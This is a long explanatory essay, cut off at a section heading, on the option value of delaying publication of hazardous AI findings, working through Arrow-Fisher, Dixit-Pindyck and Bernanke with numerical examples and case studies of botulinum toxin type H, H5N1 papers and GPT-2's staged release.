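# The option value of delaying irreversible publication of AI findings

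## What does it mean to treat publication as an option?

People who discover something about artificial intelligence have to decide whether and when to publish it. The discovery might be an experimental result, a method for training or manipulating a model, or a weakness in a system that others depend on. Most such findings do more good the more widely they spread. Some also help people who want to cause harm, and often no one knows how much at the time of the discovery.

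A researcher who withholds a finding this month can usually publish it next month, but publication cannot be undone. Economists studied the same asymmetry in the 1970s, in decisions about building on wild land. They worked out the value of being able to postpone an irreversible choice instead of having to make it now or never, which they call option value. In AI research, option value is a possible reason to delay publishing a finding even when publishing it today looks good on balance.

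### Why nobody can take a publication back

AI researchers post much of their work on arXiv, a public preprint server for papers that have not yet gone through journal review. According to its help page, *Withdrawing an article*, an author can delete a submission until arXiv announces it, but after that nobody can remove it completely. A withdrawal adds a new version with a notice and a reason, and the full text of the earlier versions stays available from the same page. Biologists work under much the same rule on bioRxiv. *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) says that a posted article stays up except in extraordinary circumstances, and that authors withdraw a paper to alert the community to its flaws. Withdrawn papers are also not hard to collect in bulk, and Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) compiled a dataset of more than 14,000 from arXiv.

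Withdrawing a paper does little to undo its publication, as a recent case shows. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, reporting solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others relied. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* that every earlier version will stay public under OpenAI's own policy.

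Withdrawal was enough for the three mistaken papers, because mathematicians only needed a warning not to build on them. But if the three manuscripts had been correct and had explained how to break a cipher that banks use, withdrawing them would have shown every reader which three of the 722 to save. By contrast, OpenAI can still choose when to release what it kept back. It did not publish the model, and Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

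Formal retraction by a journal has a poor record too. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction, and only 5.4% of them acknowledged the retraction. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (Shepperd and Yousefi, 2023) found a median gap of 68 days between publication and retraction, which is ample time for copying, and that versions other than the publisher's official one tend to stay available. The retracted work in these studies was mostly faulty or improper, so they are evidence about the spread of dangerous knowledge only by analogy. Retraction would probably work less well on dangerous findings, because readers have a reason to drop a claim when they learn that it is false, but not when they learn that it is true and dangerous. Publicity can make readers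 aware that false work was retracted. In one earlier study that Hsiao and Schneider list, about 72% of the citations made from 2011 to 2018 to Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine and autism mentioned its retraction. Publicity about a dangerous finding would instead draw more readers to it.

### Options with and without a contract

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the standard example of paying today for the right to buy a share at $50 in six months. If the share then trades at $70, the holder can buy it and gain $20, minus what the option cost. If it trades at $30, the holder can decline to buy and lose only what the option cost. Because the holder can take the good outcomes and decline the bad ones, greater uncertainty about the share's future price makes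 the option worth more.

A real option works the same way but needs no such contract. Sunstein's example is land with gold under it. Mining the gold may cost more than it would sell for, but the land is still valuable because the cost of mining may fall. Similarly, whoever holds an unpublished finding can publish it at any time or never, and publishing uses up the option. But nobody else is allowed to mine the owner's gold, whereas a finding can leak or another group can make it independently. A holder who has kept quiet for a long time may also find it harder to publish than expected.

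The option to wait has value only if three conditions hold. First, publication must be irreversible, or nearly so. If a laboratory could erase a paper from every reader's files and memory, it would do better to publish at once and erase the paper if things went badly. Second, the consequences must be uncertain, because a laboratory that already knows them has no reason to wait. Third, the laboratory must be able to learn something before publishing that could change its decision. If it would publish whatever its tests showed, it gains nothing by waiting for the results.

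People tend to forget that delaying publication has option value only if they might learn something relevant while they wait. Nearly every decision to publish is uncertain and hard to undo, which seems to favor caution, but without new information they would face the same decision a year later.

The economics began with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), in which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered land that its owner could either develop or preserve. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows what the preserved land will be worth. An owner who compares only today's expected benefits of the two uses overlooks a drawback of developing, which is that the owner can no longer act on later evidence that the land was worth preserving. Arrow and Fisher showed that this drawback exists even for an owner who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry reached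 a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the "irreversibility effect". Economists use the term quasi-option value for the part of the gain from waiting that comes from learning, given that one waits.

Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). They argued that a firm should build a factory only if the expected returns cover both the cost of building and the value of the chance to wait and see, which the firm gives up by building today. The usual rule counted only the cost. Their option value differs from quasi-option value, and confusing the two leads to bad advice. A positive option value in their sense means that waiting is better than acting now, because it already accounts for the losses from waiting. Quasi-option value can be positive even when acting now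 is better, since what is learned may be worth less than what the delay gives up.

### Sunstein's principle, and his doubt about it

Sunstein drew on this economics for his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. It holds that when regulators face an irreversible loss and are unsure of its timing, size and likelihood, they should be willing to give something up to keep their choices open. They might spend money or accept the burden of some other precaution. If the danger turns out to be slight, they let the option lapse and don't recover what they gave up. The principle is fairly modest, since it supports giving up more than one otherwise would to avoid a permanent loss, but not an unlimited amount.

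His main case is climate change, where the cautious policy is to "act, then learn". Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits for better science may lose choices. But publishing a hazardous finding closes off choices, so caution there usually means waiting. Anyone who borrows the principle from environmental law therefore has to work out whether acting or waiting keeps choices open in the new case.

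Sunstein also raised a doubt that applies to publication. In one sense, every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he cannot get the afternoon back. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, the oil does not arrive when it otherwise would have. Similarly, if a laboratory waits a year to publish a technique for detecting when a model deceives its users, other developers spend that year without it, and later publication does not give them the year back. Publishing and waiting therefore both involve irreversible losses, but publishing usually closes off more of the later choices than waiting does, by a margin that depends on the finding.

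Sunstein's essay also discusses a second meaning of irreversibility, which people who worry about dangerous research sometimes shift to. Some losses, such as the extinction of a species, seem different in kind from anything that might compensate for them. The worst harms from a finding may well be irreversible in this sense. But this meaning concerns how to think about the loss. Unlike the option-value meaning, it provides no argument about timing, and Sunstein says that it does not by itself recommend any particular approach.

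### Findings that can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He set aside harm from false information, and he did not estimate how common or serious information hazards are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

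Three kinds of AI finding fit the definition, and they do so in different ways.

- A method can enable misuse. An example is a form of words that gets a chatbot to hand over instructions its developer trained it to refuse.
- An insight can speed up capabilities. Suppose a researcher notices that a small change to training gives the same performance for half the computing power. No one has to misuse this for it to be a hazard. The worry is that every developer moves faster, the careless ones included, and that safety work has less time to keep up.
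- An AI system can find a weakness in software or cryptography, such as a flaw in a common web server that lets a stranger read passwords from its memory.

How much a researcher has to withhold depends on which part of the finding is dangerous. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, where the danger lies in specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable reader. The exact wording of the chatbot trick is closer to a data hazard, so a researcher could report that such a trick exists and keep the wording private. This is a form of partial disclosure, which means publishing that a finding exists, or what follows from it, without the details needed to use it. The training insight is nearly a pure idea hazard, since one sentence may be enough to reveal it. Bostrom also notes that merely showing something to be possible,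 as with the nuclear bomb, can help others to repeat it.

He adds attention hazards, which arise when someone draws attention to a potent possibility that is already public. An attacker has a huge number of avenues to search, and a warning about one shortens the search. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after the Thatcher government tried to ban it. Withholding a finding or its dangerous details, while keeping the ability to publish later, therefore works best when few people know there is anything to withhold.

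### Waiting to learn and waiting to defend

Researchers who hold a finding back may be doing so for either of two reasons, and discussions of delay often run them together.

One reason to delay is to learn whether publication would be harmful. The laboratory with the chatbot trick may not know whether the extracted instructions are accurate enough to help a criminal. It can ask specialists to test them, then publish if the instructions are worthless, though it may withhold the details permanently if they work. The value of waiting for this reason is option value in the economists' sense, so all three conditions have to hold.

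The other reason to delay is to give somebody time to build a defence. The finder of the web server flaw may know that publishing today would hurt people, and that publishing after the maintainers have repaired the server and users have installed the repair would hurt almost nobody. Waiting helps because the world changes in the meantime, and it would help even if the finder had no doubts about the flaw and could predict every step of that change. Economists would therefore hardly need the theory of options to recommend this kind of delay.

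A team that delays publication to learn more can run its tests in secret. A team that is waiting for a defence must practise private notification, which means telling the people who can build the defence before telling the public, and each person told could leak the finding. The first kind of delay ends when the team has the evidence it needs, and the second ends when the defence is in place. To judge whether a delay is justified, an outsider can ask a team that is still learning which result would change its decision, and a team that is waiting for a defence who is building it and when they expect to finish. A team that cannot answer is probably just putting the decision off.

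Often both reasons apply to the same finding. The person who found the server flaw may want to wait both to learn how easily an attacker could exploit it and to let the repair go out. The case for waiting to defend is much weaker for the training insight, because no maintainer can issue a patch against cheaper computation. Governments and safety researchers might use the time to prepare, but it is hard to say what they would have to finish before publication became safe.

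The simplest argument for delay is that nobody can take back a published finding, while the holder of a withheld one can usually publish it later. The argument also assumes that the effects of publishing are uncertain, and that with time the holder will learn more about them or others will be better protected against them. Waiting lets the holder make the same choice later with more knowledge or less danger. So the holder should wait, unless the disadvantages of delay outweigh the benefits of that knowledge and protection.

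## How is the value of waiting calculated?

To work out whether waiting is worthwhile, the holder of a finding has to put numbers on both the benefits and the drawbacks of delay. The following example is hypothetical and uses made-up round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Publishing today

If the laboratory with the chatbot trick publishes, other developers can repair their models. If the extracted instructions are too inaccurate to help a criminal, the finding is harmless and publishing is worth +10. If they are accurate, publishing is worth −30, even including the benefit of the repairs. The laboratory puts the chance of harm at 20%. Never publishing is worth 0. The units are arbitrary, because multiplying every value by the same positive number would not change which choice is best.

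The expected net value of publishing now, V0, weights each outcome by its probability:

V0 = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 8 − 6 = 2

Publication narrowly passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, which requires only that an action's expected net value be above zero. Publication's expected net value would be zero at a 25% chance of harm, and above that the laboratory would do better never to publish.

The ordinary test compares only publishing now with never publishing. The laboratory could also withhold the finding for a year, learn what it can, and then decide whether to publish.

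### Waiting a year

Waiting reduces a finding's value even if nothing leaks, because a result that comes out later is useful for less time before newer work replaces it. Suppose a year's delay reduces the value by 15%. Criminals would also have less time to use the finding, so the 15% reduction applies to the harms as well as the benefits.

Suppose that a perfect test is available during the year. The laboratory will publish if the finding turns out to be harmless, which has a probability of 80%, and otherwise keep it private for good. The expected net value of deciding after the information has arrived, before any loss from delay, is VI:

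VI = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

After the delay: 0.85 × 8 = 6.8

That is more than three times the value of publishing today. But real tests are imperfect. Suppose the specialists who try out the instructions catch 60% of harmful findings and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. Out of 100 findings like this one, the results would be as follows.

| | Pass the test | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (80) | 72 | 8 |
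| Harmful (20) | 8 | 12 |

If the laboratory publishes the findings that pass and withholds those the specialists flag, the 100 findings are worth 72 × 10 − 8 × 30 = 480 in total, or 4.8 each.

VI = 4.8

After the delay: 0.85 × 4.8 = 4.08

A test that misses 40% of the dangerous cases raises the finding's value from 2 to 4.08, even though one in ten of the findings that the laboratory published would still be harmful.

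Without a test, the laboratory would know no more after a year than it does today. It would publish the same finding at the same odds, for a value of 0.85 × 2 = 1.7. Waiting would then be a mistake, even though publication would be just as irreversible and its effects just as uncertain.

Waiting a year for the imperfect test is better than publishing at once unless the delay destroys more than 58% of the finding's value. If the delay reduced the benefits but not the harms, waiting would still be worth 3.72. The laboratory should pay the specialists no more than 4.08 − 2 = 2.08 for the test.

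### When the test could not change the decision

The answer depends heavily on the chance of harm. The next table repeats the calculation for chances of 5% and 40%, with everything else the same. The three columns for waiting include the loss from delay.

| Chance of harm | Publish now (V0) | Wait, perfect test | Wait, imperfect test | Wait, no test | Best choice if only the imperfect test is available |
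|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 8.08 | 6.8 | 6.8 | Publish now |
| 20% | 2 | 6.8 | 4.08 | 1.7 | Wait |
| 40% | −6 | 5.1 | 0.51 | 0 | Wait |

If a finding has a 5% chance of being harmful, the imperfect test is worth nothing. Out of 1,000 such findings, the specialists would flag 30 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 24% of the flagged findings would be harmful, which is just under the 25% at which publishing stops being worthwhile. A flag therefore raises the chance of harm from 5% to 24%, but a laboratory that understood this would publish with or without a flag, and would have lost a year by waiting. Even with a perfect test, the benefit would barely exceed the loss from the delay.

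If the initial chance of harm is 40%, the laboratory would not publish today, so it loses nothing by waiting. If the specialists pass the finding, the chance of harm falls to about 23%, just low enough to make publication worthwhile. The laboratory might therefore publish a finding it would otherwise have withheld, though the gain is small. With these numbers, waiting for the imperfect test is the best choice whenever the initial chance of harm is between about 11% and 43%.

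Business economists have reached the same conclusion about trials of new technology. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, finds that a pilot project is valuable only through its effect on the later decision about whether to deploy. It also cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a decision taken in stages is a real option only if a meaningful choice remains at the end. A laboratory that has promised its paper to a journal has no such choice, however many tests it runs before the publication date.

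### Two numbers called option value

At a 20% chance of harm, waiting for the imperfect test gains 4.08 − 2 = 2.08 over publishing now. This net gain combines a loss from the delay with a gain from what the laboratory learns:

Postponement: 1.7 − 2 = −0.30

Learning: 4.08 − 1.7 = 2.38

Net gain: 2.38 − 0.30 = 2.08

The learning gain of 2.38 is the quasi-option value, which economists often name after Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann. It measures how much more a year of waiting is worth if the laboratory learns something in that time than if it learns nothing. The net gain of 2.08 is the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's sense.

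Economists themselves have confused the two. Fisher argued in 2000 that they were equivalent. Mensink and Requate replied in 2005 that the Dixit-Pindyck value also contains a "pure postponement value", which is the −0.30 in the example. Traeger worked out the general relation between them in *What's the Option?* (2013), the final version of which appeared as *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014). Aslaksen and Synnestvedt had pointed out in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (2004) that whether the two values coincide depends on what the holder would do with no prospect of learning. At a 20% chance of harm, a laboratory with no such prospect would publish at once, so waiting gives something up and the two values differ. At 40% it would publish neither now nor later, so both values are 0.51.

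The distinction matters because quasi-option value can never be negative. More information cannot make a sensible decision-maker worse off, so anyone who looks only at quasi-option value will always find a reason to wait. In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing with equal odds. Quasi-option value is positive for any investor who gives the future some weight, but waiting is the right choice only if a gain one period later is worth more than two thirds of the same gain today.

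The opposite mistake is to compare quasi-option value with V0. Suppose the laboratory had a much weaker test, with a quasi-option value of only 0.5. Publishing now would yield 2, and publishing next year would still yield 1.7, so the laboratory would give up only 0.30 by waiting. It should wait because 0.5 is more than 0.30. Comparing 0.5 with 2 would wrongly favor publishing now.

The economist Freeman claimed that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. They agreed with him that a proper analysis produces quasi-option value and does not take it as an input. A laboratory that has compared 4.08 with 2 has taken the value of learning into account, and would count that value twice if it added a bonus for "keeping options open".

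The bonus makes sense only as a correction for someone who ignores future learning when valuing the options. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, describe it as the subsidy to preservation that would lead that person to the right decision. In the example, a laboratory that ignored the test would value waiting at 1.7, and a subsidy of 2.38 would raise this to the correct value of 4.08.

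The correction can be large even when waiting looks like the worse choice. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) used a mix of real and hypothetical figures to estimate it for a remote part of Mexico where botanists had found a wild perennial relative of corn. They put the expected future benefits of preserving the land at $0.763 billion and those of developing it at $3.111 billion. The chance to learn what the plant was worth still justified waiting, unless immediate development brought in at least $0.328 billion more than preservation in the first period.

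Economists also use the names inconsistently. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate choices. In the example that would be 2.08, the number that other economists attribute to Dixit and Pindyck. Readers who see an option value for a finding therefore need to check whether it already includes the cost of delay.

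### Only the bad outcomes count

The learning gain comes entirely from mistakes that the laboratory avoids. Bernanke (1980) made this point in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a theory of why business investment rises and falls. He argued that an investor should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the chance that new information will reveal the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake.

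In the example, the specialists flag 20 of the 100 findings, 12 harmful and 8 harmless. Publishing these 20 would yield an average value of (8 × 10 − 12 × 30) ÷ 20 = −14 per finding. Multiplying the chance of revealing a mistake by the mistake's size gives 0.20 × 14 = 2.8. The 15% loss reduces this to 2.38, the same quasi-option value as before. The loss from delay is only 0.30, so the laboratory should wait.

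In the 1983 version of the paper, Bernanke called this the "bad news principle". As Maoz (2004) restates it in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, willingness to invest now, given the current return, depends only on how severe the possible bad news is, not on the size of the possible good news. This is because an investor who commits today and one who waits for good news both benefit when good times come, so their outcomes differ only when good times don't come.

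Suppose a harmless finding was worth 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Its average value would still be 10 and V0 would still be 2. The laboratory would have no reason to wait to learn whether the finding was valuable, since it would lose nothing by publishing a worthless one. Changes to the possible harm do affect the value of waiting. If the chance of harm were 10% and the harm −70, V0 would again be 2, but the gain from a perfect test, before the loss from delay, would rise from 6 to 7.

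People who use the principle often omit the words "given the current return". A larger benefit does weaken the case for waiting, because it increases the loss from delay. If a harmless finding were worth 20 instead of 10, V0 would rise from 2 to 10, and a year's delay would reduce value by 1.5 instead of 0.30. A perfect test would still avoid the same harm as before. With an imperfect test, a larger benefit also increases the loss from each false alarm.

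Bernanke also warned that expected value is an unreliable guide to irreversible commitments. The finding with a V0 of 10 should wait for a perfect test, because waiting is worth 0.85 × 16 = 13.6, more than the 10. The finding with a V0 of 2 and no available test should be published immediately. A laboratory that published the findings with the highest V0 first and held back those with a low V0 would get both decisions wrong.

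*Investment under Uncertainty: Testing the Options Model with Professional Traders* offers some evidence that people with market experience reason this way. In its experiment, the choices of students and professional traders broadly matched the options model, including the bad news principle.

### Quasi-option value and the value of information

Decision theorists have an older measure, the value of information, which is the difference between the best a person can do with the information and the best they can do without it. With the test, the laboratory's best choice is to wait, which is worth 4.08. Without it, the best choice is to publish now, which is worth 2. The test is therefore worth 2.08, less than the quasi-option value of 2.38.

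Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information but bounded by it. Fisher and Hanemann explain that quasi-option value is always equal to or greater than the value of information because it is a conditional value. It assumes that the holder waits, and measures how much better it is to wait with the information than without it. A laboratory without a test would not have waited, so part of the 2.38 only makes up for the delay.

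The gap closes when the laboratory would withhold the finding anyway, as it would at a 40% chance of harm. It is widest when publishing now is the best choice even with the test available. If the year's delay destroyed 70% of the finding's value, waiting would be worth 1.44 with the imperfect test and 0.60 without it, giving a quasi-option value of 0.84. But publishing today would be worth 2, so the laboratory would do that and never run the test, and the information would be worth nothing to it.

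All of this assumes that the laboratory must publish everything or nothing. Hanemann noted that some of his conclusions need modifying when a developer can choose any level of development in between. According to Fisher and Krutilla, he had shown that the prospect of learning does not always reduce the best amount of development today in that case. Likewise, a laboratory that could publish only part of its findings cannot assume that a coming test is a reason to publish less now. It has to calculate the value of each version separately.

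### When the information could arrive at any time

So far we have assumed that the test takes exactly a year, but more often nobody knows when the answer will come. The learning rate, a, is the yearly rate at which decision-relevant information arrives while the laboratory withholds the finding. If a is 1, the information takes a year on average, and if a is 0.5, it takes two years. The loss rate, ρ, is the share of the finding's value lost per year of delay, which is 0.15 here.

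Now consider waiting one more day. There is a chance of about a/365 that the information arrives, and if it does, the finding's value rises from V0 to VI. Against that, the laboratory loses about ρ/365 of V0 by not publishing today. Waiting is better if the expected gain is larger than the loss. The factor of 365 cancels, which leaves a simple rule:

Wait if a(VI − V0) > ρV0

The same rule follows from the total value of waiting until the information arrives, which is aVI/(a + ρ). With the imperfect test and a learning rate of 1, that is 4.8/1.15 = 4.17, close to the 4.08 for a fixed one-year wait. The rule omits the chance that the finding leaks or that someone else makes it, which makes waiting less worthwhile.

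For the imperfect test, the left side is a × 2.8 and the right side is 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the learning rate a is above about 0.11, so the laboratory could wait for an answer that takes nine years on average. At a 5% chance of harm, the perfect test raises the value only from 8 to 9.5, and each year of delay loses 1.2. The learning rate would have to be above 0.8, so the laboratory should wait only if it expects an answer within 15 months on average. The imperfect test would not justify waiting at any learning rate, because at 5% VI is no higher than V0.

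Theorists commonly model information as arriving at random times. For example, *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) includes a case in which a signal arrives at an unpredictable moment and reveals whether a product is good or bad.

If the learning rate is constant and waiting is right today, waiting will still be right next year if no information has arrived, and so on indefinitely. This makes sense for a laboratory waiting for an outside event that could happen at any time, but less sense for one whose specialists have tried everything they can think of, because a has then fallen, perhaps to zero. The laboratory should estimate a again whenever a test ends without an answer. Once the left side of the rule no longer exceeds the right, it should use what it knows to decide whether to publish or withhold permanently.

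### Which numbers a laboratory can know

The accuracy of the test is the easiest input to estimate. The laboratory can give its specialists a mix of instructions it already knows to be accurate or useless, then count their mistakes. A small sample leaves a wide range of uncertainty. If the specialists caught 12 out of 20 harmful examples, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. But waiting would be worth about 2.9 at the low end and 5.2 at the high end, both more than 2. With the same rate of false alarms, a test that caught only one harmful finding in five would be enough to keep the value of waiting above 2.

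The laboratory can also estimate *a* fairly well when it runs the test itself, because it knows how long the specialists need. When it is waiting for someone else to discover something, its estimate is mostly a guess. It can estimate ρ from how quickly similar past findings lost their usefulness, though a fast-moving field may offer few good comparisons. It can roughly estimate the benefit by asking other developers what they would do with the finding.

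The chance of harm and its size are mostly guesses. A laboratory with a new kind of finding has no record of how often earlier publications led to harm. The decision also depends most on these guesses. If the harm were −15 instead of −30, V0 would be 5 and waiting for the imperfect test would be worth 5.1, so the two options would be nearly equal. If it were −60, V0 would be −4 and waiting would be worth 2.04. The choice would then be between waiting and never publishing, since an ordinary cost-benefit test would already have ruled out publishing today.

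The OECD reports that environmental economics has few estimates of quasi-option value for real decisions. It describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but much less than settling ordinary questions about the forests' value did. A laboratory might likewise do better to spend its first week estimating the size of the harm than working out the details of option theory.

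Uncertainty about a guess can be a reason to wait if someone can reduce it. Suppose the laboratory got its 20% because half its advisers put the chance of harm at 5% and the other half at 35%, and it trusts both groups equally. If it had to decide today, it should use the average, and V0 would be 2. But suppose a year of work would show which group was right, without revealing whether this particular finding was harmful. If the chance was 5%, the laboratory would publish, with an expected value of 8. If it was 35%, the laboratory would withhold the finding, with a value of 0. VI would therefore be 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. The delay reduces this to 3.4, which is still more than the 2 expected from publishing now.

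## What can be learned while a finding is withheld?

Waiting has value only if the learning rate *a* is above zero, and a laboratory that withholds a finding may prevent itself from getting the information it needs. The learning rate depends on where that information would come from.

A laboratory can learn some things just by waiting. While the laboratory with the chatbot trick withholds its finding, other groups may publish related work, developers may release models on which the trick no longer works, and the police may report a crime that used something similar. Economists call this passive learning, and the laboratory cannot speed it up.

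Other information has to be sought through active learning, which takes money or effort. The laboratory can pay specialists to try out the extracted instructions, ask outside experts to review the finding, or share it in confidence with a few organizations.

Some facts come out only after publication. Specialists can tell beforehand whether the instructions work, but not how many criminals would use them or what good uses other people would find for the technique. For facts like these, *a* is zero while the laboratory withholds the finding. If these are the only facts it still wants to know, it may as well decide now whether to publish.

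### A toxin that doctors could already treat

The clearest case of new information reversing a decision to withhold comes from microbiology. In October 2013, a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known, made by bacteria from a baby with botulism. Scientists already had antitoxins against the seven known types, A to G. *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, an article from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that none of these antitoxins neutralized the new toxin in tests on mice. The team called it type H. Its genetic sequence might have let someone manufacture a poison with no treatment, so the team published two papers without it and planned to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

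Waiting for a treatment was sensible, but the people best placed to look for one did not have the strain to test. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. Officials from several federal agencies asked for it at a meeting in May 2012 to find out whether the government's stockpiled treatments would work. These officials had not recommended keeping the sequence secret. Andreas Rummel, a researcher in Germany, asked for even part of the sequence, which he said would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. By his account, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin.

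Once the CDC had the strain, it took less than a year to test the stockpiled antitoxin against type H. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the antitoxin protected against the toxin, both in the CDC's tests on mice and in other studies on nerve cells. The toxin was a natural hybrid. The part that damages nerve cells resembled type F, but the part antibodies recognize resembled type A, so antitoxin against type A worked on it. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the first papers. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older antitoxin, and guessed that it was weaker.

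Existing antitoxins turned out to work less well against the new toxin than they first seemed to. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, reports that they neutralize it 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralize the standard toxins. Still, doctors had a treatment, while the California team had believed there was none.

Given what the team knew in 2013, it was reasonable to keep the sequence from the public. One of the journal's reviewers agreed that the risk of misuse outweighed the case for immediate release, and advised waiting a year or two to publish everything. Keeping the strain from the CDC is much harder to defend, because it held *a* near zero for more than two years. Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, argued in a commentary that the team could have shared the sequence in confidence with other laboratories,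 which could then have tested the finding. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) adds that the secrecy limited how many groups could work on the treatment the team was waiting for.

### Two votes on bird flu

The same advisory board had reversed itself a few years earlier. In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The board read the manuscripts that autumn and judged that the risks of publishing them outweighed the benefits. In December, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts, it voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It endorsed publication after the researchers briefed it in person and clarified their manuscripts. The full papers appeared in May and June 2012, about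 half a year after the first vote.

New experiments probably didn't change the board's mind, because in January 2012 the researchers agreed to stop work with the altered viruses for 60 days, a pause that lasted a year according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. By the second vote, the board had mostly gained the authors' own explanation of their work, which it could probably have had before the first. A reviewer who is about to recommend a long delay should therefore start by questioning the people who made the finding. This is the easiest kind of active learning, though it may not settle the matter. Lewis and colleagues wrote years later that the arguments over the H5N1 papers remained largely unresolved.

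### GPT-2, a release in four stages

The main precedent in AI is OpenAI's staged release in 2019 of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs but was far weaker than those in general use today. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse, so it described the model in a paper but at first released only the smallest of four versions. The others followed over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) gives the release dates and the size of each version in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

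| 2019 | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million parameters, and a dataset of text written by all four versions |
| August | 774 million parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion parameters |

Releasing the model in stages let OpenAI gather information that normally comes only after publication. OpenAI could watch what people did with a small version while it kept the larger ones private. It also gave four outside partners early access for research.

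Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news articles chosen from GPT-2's best attempts. Readers found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75%, much the same as for real *New York Times* articles. A second study, without the hand-picking, found that going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing. The resulting models wrote consistent propaganda, and an existing detector missed most of it. The University of Oregon worked on measuring the model's biases, and the University of Texas worked on how well statistical methods could detect its text.

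OpenAI also ran its own studies. It built a detector that recognized text from the largest version about 95% of the time. It monitored online forums and found people talking about misuse, but nobody writing the code for it. It admitted that it could not see much of what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

Some of these results were alarming and others reassuring, and it is hard to tell which, if any, influenced OpenAI's release decisions. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that the partners' research and the public's use of the 774-million-parameter version would factor into later decisions. But that month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modeling had trained a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding. The computing cost about $50,000, and anyone could download the model.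 Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, had planned to publish his own replication but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

By November, other groups had released models larger than GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. That reason has little to do with option value, though it may have been a good one. It is hard to see what OpenAI could still have learned by then that would have justified withholding the model longer.

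Critics doubted that the delay had achieved much. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks without rigorously assessing them, and that withholding the model kept independent researchers from studying those risks. Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, told MIT Technology Review that secrecy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text they generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the magazine that a staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent.

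Cohen's argument is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI detected generated text better with a different kind of model than with a version of GPT-2 of the same size, and anyone could train a detector on the sample text it published in May. Huyen's objection is more serious. OpenAI conceded that motivated people could reproduce the model from what it had described and released, so it had given up much of the option to delay in February. The schedule also left little time for this kind of research. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report, wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that substantial studies of a system's effects on society take weeks, months and sometimes years.

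### When harm shows up only in use

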